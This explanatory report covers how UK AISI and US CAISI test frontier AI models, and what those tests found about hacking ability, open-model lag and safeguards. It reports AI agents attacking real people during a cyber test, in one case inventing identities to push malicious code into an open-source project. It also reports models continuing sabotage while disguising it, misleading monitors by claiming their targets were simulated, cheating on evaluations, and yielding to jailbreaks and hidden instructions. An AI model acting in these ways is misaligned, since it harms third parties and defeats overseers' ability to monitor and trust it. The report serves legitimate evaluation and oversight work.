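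### Why companies limit access

If a model's weights leak, anyone who obtains a copy can remove its safeguards. Even limited access carries some risk. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's architecture and size from the probabilities it returned. A reduced-safeguard model could also help a dishonest tester carry out a cyber-attack. They propose letting testers run their tools on the company's computers, where they can study the model's internals without receiving its weights. Embedding testers at the company offers even tighter control, because the company can supervise them and limit what they take out of the building.

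Companies have some reason to be cautious about giving AISI their models. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. Failing to contain agents is a different danger from leaking model weights, but a company might reasonably ask about both before sending its most capable model to an outside laboratory. Testing in-house would not necessarily be safer, since several developers had similar incidents.

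Trade secrets are harder to protect because people remember them. An evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably restrict where assessors can work afterwards. Companies may also fear that evaluators will discover misconduct and create legal trouble. The September paper by Charnock and colleagues recommends agreeing in advance on how to publish findings and what the company may redact. It also proposes that the evaluator keep editorial control, so that a company could not use confidentiality to remove criticism.

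Release schedules are the remaining constraint. Supporting a test takes time from engineers who are also preparing the launch, and a standard contract or a dedicated liaison can reduce that burden only somewhat. Waiting for a review to finish is a greater burden. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so two consecutive 30-day reviews would have delayed the second model by more than a month. The companies could let the reviews overlap if the testers had enough staff to run both. They could also let evaluators follow each model through training, leaving less work for the last weeks before launch.

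## How a government test of an unreleased model is run

Testers do most of the work on an evaluation before the model arrives. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the institute's whole procedure, though some of it was still an aim then and AISI's tools have improved since. CAISI probably works similarly, as the two bodies tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

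### Choosing the question

Testers start with a way people could be harmed, then ask who might cause the harm, what steps that person would have to take, and where a model could help. AISI calls this risk modelling. If the concern is an untrained person attacking a company's computers, the test should use the kind of questions such a person would ask, because an expert's carefully worded prompts would measure a different risk. AISI suggests taking the untrained person's questions from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems.

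The tests also have to cover every step. AISI found that a model's scores could vary greatly between branches of hacking, so a low score in one did not show that the model would be of little use to an attacker. When a step is too dangerous to test directly, testers use a proxy, a harmless task meant to require the same skill, and ask specialists to check that it does.

Ideally the testers also decide in advance what result would be alarming, because officials can easily move a threshold once they have seen the score. AISI began working on such capability thresholds in 2024, after 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul that governments should help define them.

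AISI writes much of its report before it has the model. The draft sets out the risk, the tasks, the scoring rules, the comparisons and the kinds of headline statement the team expects to make. Research directors and outside advisers can then criticise the method without the pressure of a launch date. The team leaves the final prompts open because it cannot tune them until it has the model. Scientists call this preregistration. In medicine they usually file the plan in a public register, but AISI's plans seem to stay inside the institute, so outsiders cannot check whether the published results answer the original question.

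### A task, a solver and a scorer

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, software it built for its own use and released to everyone in April 2024. A complete test in Inspect is called a *task*. It contains a set of questions with their correct answers, and specifies a *solver*, which puts each question to the model and obtains an answer, and a *scorer*, which marks the answer.

A task might have a single question, such as "A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 16:25. How many minutes does the journey take?" The correct answer is 95. The simplest solver sends the question to the model and returns its reply. A more elaborate solver might tell the model to work step by step, give it a calculator, or ask it to check its answer and try again. The scorer gives one point if the reply ends with "95" and none otherwise. If Inspect runs the question ten times and nine of the answers are correct, the model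 scores 90%.

Keeping these parts separate lets testers change one while the others stay the same. If the score rises from 60% to 90% when they swap in the solver with the calculator, the questions and the marking did not cause the rise. Testers can also run last year's model through the same test.

A hacking test has the same structure. The question describes a practice computer and asks for a secret string of characters, the "flag", hidden on it. The solver is a loop in which the model types a command, reads what the computer returns and types another. The scorer only checks whether the model submitted the right flag.

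### Getting the best performance and marking it

For its hacking puzzles, AISI (2024) gave models a programming tool, a command line and the ability to edit files. On harder puzzles it added the specialist software that human competitors use. Testers call the software around a model a scaffold, and it affects the model's score.

To get a model's best performance, testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings such as the randomness of its answers, try other tools, and sometimes train the model further or bypass its safeguards. They do this on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because tuning on the scored tasks would exaggerate its ability. AISI said in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could say it was getting as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

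The developer's staff can shorten this work. AISI wants to talk to the people who know the model best and to see the company's internal results. It also wants companies to promise not to log its prompts, since the logs would reveal the test questions.

One attempt at a task proves little, because a model can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If it succeeds six times out of ten, the 95% range for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. With sixty successes out of a hundred, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. Long attempts by agents are expensive, and in 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that repeats each task only until the estimate is good enough.

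Computers can mark a flag, a number or a multiple-choice answer. Open questions reveal more but need a marking guide, which specialists write and a second AI model applies. AISI compares the second model's marks with those of human experts to check whether they are reliable. For tasks that are still too hard for the tested model, AISI can award points for each stage completed. Otherwise a model that failed at the last step would score zero, just like one that failed at the first, and officials would have no warning that it was close to being able to do the task.

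Evaluators then read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did, to find out why it got its score. They may discover that a tool crashed, that the instructions were wrong or that the model cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An agent can work for hours, so AISI has built software, including Inspect Scout and Transect, to search and organise transcripts. Transect helps evaluators pick out the passages that need close reading and check their interpretation against the transcript.

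AISI also compares a new model's scores with those of public models, which it tests from time to time, or with those of people. The comparison is fair only if the testers put similar effort into each side. A team that spent a week tuning the new model and an hour on the old one would mistake the effect of its extra tuning for an improvement in the model. If it uses human volunteers, the team must decide how much time they get, whether they may search the internet and how to keep them motivated.

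Since few tests can receive all this care, AISI planned three levels of effort. A surprising result at one level sets off the next.

| Level | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many risks | A few days to run, one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Hand-tuned set-ups, new ways round safeguards, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
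| Elevated | Full red-teaming by experts, sometimes studies with human volunteers | Several weeks |

A model that needed all three levels in turn would take more than a month to test. AISI estimated that with less than a week, which is what it had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it could run its automated tests but would struggle to check the results and write them up. If the light tests miss an ability, nobody starts the deeper ones, and AISI listed how often this happens as an open scientific question. It was also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier version of the model, provided that someone could show the two were similar enough.

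### How the tests differ by field

In biology and chemistry, testers begin with question sets that measure whether a model knows the relevant science and can help find out why an experiment failed. Question sets are easy to repeat, but they cannot replace uplift studies, in which volunteers do safe practical work. Once an uplift study has shown what level of help matters, testers can use question sets to track that level in later models. AISI also tests whether restrictions on specialised software would work. In October 2026 it published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information.

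Hacking puzzles measure single skills, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. An agent has to complete a long series of steps to reach protected data in the network. Testers can count how many steps it completes, which shows whether the model can carry out a long plan.

Tests of safeguards measure how much effort a person needs to get forbidden help from a model. Testers may count the hours of expert work or the number of prompts, or check whether one trick works for every kind of request. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from a new ChatGPT model, according to The Star. Some experts work through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime. Others start from an open goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how much the model will help. Experts usually try each scenario only once because their time is scarce.

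Tests for loss of control cover a model's behaviour as well as its abilities. To test behaviour, testers give an agent an ordinary job with an opportunity to do something it should not, and see whether it does. AISI has examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research and, separately, whether they have the skills to copy themselves or break out of a sealed computer environment. A model with these skills would not necessarily use them unprompted. AISI often has a second AI model simulate the outside world's responses, so that the agent's actions do not affect real systems.

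### Secrecy and the specialist agencies

AISI uses one code name for each company and another for each pre-release test. Staff see only the information their role requires. This secrecy protects both the company's product and the tests, since a set of questions about weapons can itself be dangerous.

Specialist agencies supply knowledge of real attackers that a research institute lacks. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) works with AISI on cyber evaluations and on whether methods for reporting software flaws would suit flaws in AI safeguards. The work is more divided in the United States, where Biden's memorandum of October 2024 gave classified tests of hacking ability to the NSA, part of the Defense Department, and classified tests of nuclear and radiological risk to the Energy Department.

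The developer should receive the findings while it can still change the product. After a red-team exercise, the company tries to fix the weaknesses found and reports back to AISI. Some findings go only to companies and security agencies, and the public later gets either a shorter version or nothing. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell developers about results that affected national security, which is hardest when the explanation would be secret.

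### The cyber test that reached real people

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a test that compared a new cyber range with an older one. The team ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. To measure the models' full ability, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations.

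In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented several identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

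XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds Anthropic's count of the Mythos 5 runs to AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the task | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs is not a reliable estimate of the rate for Mythos 5 in general, because the set-up was unusually permissive and the runs were not independent. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

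The exercise was also faulty. XenoSpectrum reports that some instructions put the part of the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack that part in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. A near-impossible task may push a model towards stranger methods, but agents also left the exercise in some runs that they could have completed properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that a model with alignment training would not need that instruction.

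Nobody was watching the runs live. On the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the first of these actions, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The agents had used a connection that AISI gave them, so they had not broken out of their sealed environment.

Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* took the incident as evidence of "lax" safeguards around agent testing in general, and AISI's own account supports that judgement for this test. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but it had accepted open access for the cyber ranges with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had reason to do so, because in April 2026 it had published an experiment in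 which an agent inside a sealed environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite countermeasures.

### The pause and the three changes

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before restarting them. It made the changes with help from the NCSC and announced on 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery, that it could resume most of its work.

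AISI staff now have to justify open internet access for each test, and network controls are meant to limit what an agent can reach. AISI has also built live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task during an evaluation. It now designs test environments to limit the damage in case a capable model tries to exceed its instructions, and it checks that each test can be solved in the intended way.

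AISI called this a first phase. "Most" evaluations had resumed in October. In August it had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. When AISI published its study of why the model had behaved this way, on 23 October, an independent review by METR was still to come.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case with invented replies in place of the real internet. During a long task, a model's software condenses its earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not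 to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Operators would normally put such an instruction in the main prompt, where a model might give it more weight, but the result is a good reason not to rely mainly on instructions to prevent attacks.

In the study, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A live monitor that reads this reasoning may be misled by it. Anthropic concluded that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason. Monitoring therefore has to check what an agent does on the network, regardless of what it writes about its intentions.

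Tighter containment makes a test less realistic. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so an agent tested without internet access may appear weaker than it is. Invented replies are safer, but Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result. They are working on more convincing simulations, but until they succeed, the newest models will be the hardest to test both safely and accurately.

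AISI's own security monitoring detected the problem, and AISI stopped it quickly and published an account within a week. This is some evidence that AISI can handle a failure, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent one, because the agents had been active for days and a stranger's caution stopped the worst attempt. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, similarly warns testers against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends rehearsed emergency shutdowns and credentials that expire quickly. These measures require engineers as well as AI researchers. AISI needed nine weeks even though it could draw on several teams and the NCSC, and CAISI would have to meet the same standard with a much smaller staff.

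## What the tests have found

AISI and CAISI have published detailed results for only a fraction of the models they have tested, and most of the results published in 2026 concerned hacking. The public record begins with two joint reports, one on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one on OpenAI's o1 that December. UK AISI's website lists no later joint report on an American model. The two institutes' next public joint assessment, in July 2026, was of a Chinese model.

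### Two years of results in one report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, collects the institute's results to that point. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 and does not name them or their makers, so readers can see how the best available model improved but cannot compare companies. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model.

AISI sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of experience. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of these, and two years later they averaged 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. AISI also estimated the longest tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need.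 That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

AISI tested scientific knowledge with two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reported that models now score up to 60% higher than these experts in relative terms, which would be about 61% in biology. On biology questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, which would be a little over 80%.

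The study closest to a real misuse scenario asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for viral recovery, the production of live virus from genetic material. Some had a frontier model, and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

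AISI had some plans written by models tested in a laboratory and found them feasible. It also reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but gave no success rates for this work. Novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may be because the most diligent ones asked more questions. In 2025, models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order.

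The tests of autonomy show a similar rise. In late 2023, the best models completed under 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. AISI also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. Across 11 of these tasks, the best score was under 5% in early 2023, and two models scored over 60% in summer 2025.

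A model that scores 60% on separate tasks has much less than a 60% chance of escaping, because the tasks were simplified and real self-replication would require it to do several things in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of getting through each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The leading models did well at obtaining money and computing power but badly at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there.

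AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model had underperformed on purpose without being told to, and found none. The search relied on an automated monitor that read what the models wrote, so it could have missed a model that kept such a plan out of its written reasoning.

In an AISI study with more than 76,000 participants, larger models were better at changing political opinions, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In a separate AISI experiment, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used ordinary internet search.

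AISI and the government both promised that the report would become a regular publication, but AISI's list showed no second edition by the end of October 2026. AISI has published its detailed 2026 results as separate articles, mostly on hacking and on how models behave. The public figures for general models' knowledge of biology and chemistry are therefore about a year old, even though AISI treats those fields as among its main concerns.

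### Hacking ability in 2026

The biggest jump UK AISI has reported came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first of two kinds of test described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a set of hacking puzzles of varying difficulty, with an average of five attempts at each. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert puzzles. No model had solved even one of those before April 2025.

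The second was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It could not finish another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial machinery.

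AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published results for that version and GPT-5.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table also includes Kimi K3, a Chinese model that AISI and CAISI tested in July.

| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | Average steps completed, of 32 | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | Not completed |
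| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | — | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | — | Not completed |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | — |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close together. The 95% ranges for 3 and for 6 successes in 10 overlap widely, so the two versions of Mythos Preview could be equally good at The Last Ones. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is stronger evidence of improvement. AISI concluded from this that its picture of the most capable models can go out of date without any new release.

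The test ranges have no defenders and contain weaknesses that AISI planted, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This is still a serious finding, since many small organisations have poor defences.

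AISI also recalculated the pace of progress using the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% above. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that task length was doubling every eight months under both standards. By February 2026 its estimate for the 80% standard was 4.7 months. An eight-month doubling time multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, compared with almost six for 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR's figures for software work, analysed in the same way, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months.

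Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends, but the test could not show by how much. Only six of AISI's puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which was one-fortieth of the token budget for the ranges. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare old and new models on the same terms and some of them still fail. The doubling times are useful for showing the general trend, but they understate what an attacker with a large budget could get from the same model.

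By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. AISI is building harder ranges with active defenders.

### What models did when nobody told them to

Other tests examine how a model behaves when it has the chance to do harm. AISI ran Mythos Preview as an agent on AI safety research and looked for sabotage. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model did not start any sabotage on its own. AISI then gave it a record in which its earlier reasoning and actions were already leading to sabotage, to see whether it would stop. It continued toward sabotage twice as often as its predecessors and often tried to disguise this.

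These results are compatible because the second test introduces the bad behaviour itself and measures only whether the model stops. The second result is more worrying, because a mistake or a hostile instruction early in a long-running agent's work could also lead it to behave badly.

In September 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, as Mythos 5 tried to do to a real project during AISI's cyber test in July. Socket, which sells software-security tools, cites a more favourable result for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In another simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra's behaviour triggered 34 serious warnings, compared with 73 for a model called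 Sol. A model can behave better on average but worse in one dangerous situation, so a single alignment score would hide the behaviour that matters most to open-source maintainers.

When the government announced the Trends Report in December 2025, it said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The July incident made that statement out of date within eight months.

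### How far behind the open models are

The institutes also have to ask how soon an ability found in a closed model will appear in open-weight models, which anyone can use and whose safeguards users can remove. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the delay for hacking at four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the delay was six to ten months.

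AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It gave each model five attempts at 70 hacking puzzles and ten attempts at The Last Ones, then compared its release date with those of closed models that had performed about as well. On the puzzles, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

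DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the range does not match the headline finding. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new, so on long attacks DeepSeek was more than seven months behind the best models. AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence than its puzzles because it has few ranges, but a long attack is closer to what a criminal would attempt than a puzzle is.

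Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On puzzles that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per puzzle and DeepSeek $0.28. An attacker who does not need the best model could make dozens of attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

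AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so the true delay may be slightly shorter. The figure comes from open models that matched closed ones released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI does not claim that open developers will match those two in four to seven months. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models.

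### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

CAISI's published work since 2025 consists largely of assessments of Chinese models, which its mandate from Lutnick requires. It does not need any company's consent for them. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without sending any queries to Z.ai. It checked its setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. Kimi K3's weights were not yet out when AISI and CAISI tested it, so they had to use a hosted version, which limited the tests they could run. They still did not need the special access that an unreleased American model requires, because Moonshot AI had already put the model on the market.

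| Model | Published | Tests of ability | CAISI's main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 13 | Best American model ahead on almost every test |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 | Best Chinese model so far, behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 | Level with a model from December 2025, or from February 2026 in hacking |
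| Kimi K3, with AISI | July 2026 | 2 | Well behind in hacking |

The September 2025 report, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, was the broadest, covering 19 benchmarks, including some on security and censorship. CAISI hid instructions in material that agents would read during their work. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than agents built on the leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

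In December, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. A reviewer who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

#### The eight-month figure

To turn scores on different benchmarks into a lag in months, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the student's ability θ (theta) and the question's difficulty δ (delta) from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance of success depends on the difference between them:

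p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a points scale like chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time. The trend line that CAISI drew through the leading American models had passed DeepSeek's level about eight months earlier.

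DeepSeek reported that V4 performed as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. CAISI's scores partly support that claim. The table below compares V4 with Opus 4.6 on the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% |
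| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |

On six of the nine benchmarks, the models score within five points of each other. DeepSeek's lag comes from the other three, where it is 14 to 17 points behind. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning each had only one benchmark, so those two benchmarks and PortBench made up half of the total weight. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking tasks and estimated DeepSeek's results on the rest. A different choice of fields could have produced a noticeably shorter lag.

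There are still good reasons to weigh those three heavily. The science and mathematics scores are mostly above 90%, as almost any strong model's would be, so they do not distinguish the best models from good ones. PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, so developers cannot have trained a model on its answers. CAISI also fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report about its own product.

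Other measurements suggest a shorter lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average, by its own index. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on hacking puzzles. Neither measures quite the same thing as CAISI, since Epoch uses whichever open model is best at the time and AISI's figure covers only hacking. Brand and Lambert (2026) summarised CAISI's May chart as showing a widening gap in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models. CAISI's next assessment found a shorter lag, about six months for GLM-5.2. The eight-month figure is best read as a result for one model by one method, and is a poor basis for predicting when Chinese developers will match a particular American release.

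#### The GLM-5.2 results and the comparison they make

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is also the source of CAISI's most detailed figures for recent American models, which it tested for comparison.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning a known flaw into an attack) | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
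| PortBench (software) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |

Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the puzzles. In each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, a model gets a real flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can. When CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench two weeks later, it scored 32% and never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best American models did so on about half of the tasks. Set-up and counting can move these scores by a few points, as GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the Kimi report and 21% in the earlier one.

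GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in 10 exercises that asked it to build a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, none of 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent worked on it, a clear improvement on DeepSeek's models a year earlier.

The safeguard comparison favours the American products because CAISI ran them as customers get them, with the companies' separate filters switched on, but ran the Chinese models from their weights alone. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is fair for a business that would run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but it may exaggerate the difference for someone using Z.ai's app.

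The sharpest objection to CAISI's assessments is about how officials have presented them. Lutnick announced the September 2025 report with the words "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The developer Eric Hartford replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. He was right that poor resistance to hijacking is a weakness, not proof of hostile intent. The institute had a mandate to look for backdoors, but finding none would not prove that none existed, since a well-made backdoor stays inactive until someone triggers it.

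CAISI does not appear to have adjusted its scores to suit the minister. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar results, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July it reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it.

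### Flaws found and fixed

Measurements of a model's abilities help governments prepare for as long as the model is in use. Details of a flaw in its safeguards are useful mainly to the developer, who can fix it, and to attackers until it is fixed, so the public usually learns only how many flaws the institutes found or how long the search took.

AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works for many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it has tested. The best public evidence that safeguards have still improved is a comparison of two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours to break the second's and had to invent a new method.

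The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the announcement of the Trends Report, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Two models tested on one subject, biology, are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Biology is among the best-defended areas, and AISI found it much easier to get past the safeguards on other kinds of request, sometimes without any special technique. In one public contest, models' capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack, and AISI concluded that protection depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into it.

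The seven hours that a human expert needed may also be a poor guide to the effort future attackers will need, because the search for jailbreaks can now be automated. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reported that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. AISI did not publish a list showing how serious each one was or how quickly the companies fixed it. Beaumont also reported 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with the security company Gray Swan in which people attacked AI agents. That figure probably counts successful attacks, many of which would have exploited the same few weaknesses.

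It is hard to say how much safer these repairs have made the products, because companies added several new layers of protection in the same period. AISI has also kept finding flaws after the known ones were fixed, so no system has yet been shown to be free of them. Still, each repair removes a method that AISI's experts had shown to work, and companies' own testers had missed at least some of these methods.

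CAISI has a thinner record of finding flaws than AISI. According to a claim that circulated in July 2026, the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several flaws and CAISI with none. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. The claim fits the difference in size between the two institutes, but it would be weak evidence about how good CAISI's testers are, because the developer decides what a system card mentions. In September 2025, OpenAI credited CAISI with discovering two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed.

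### Tested and published

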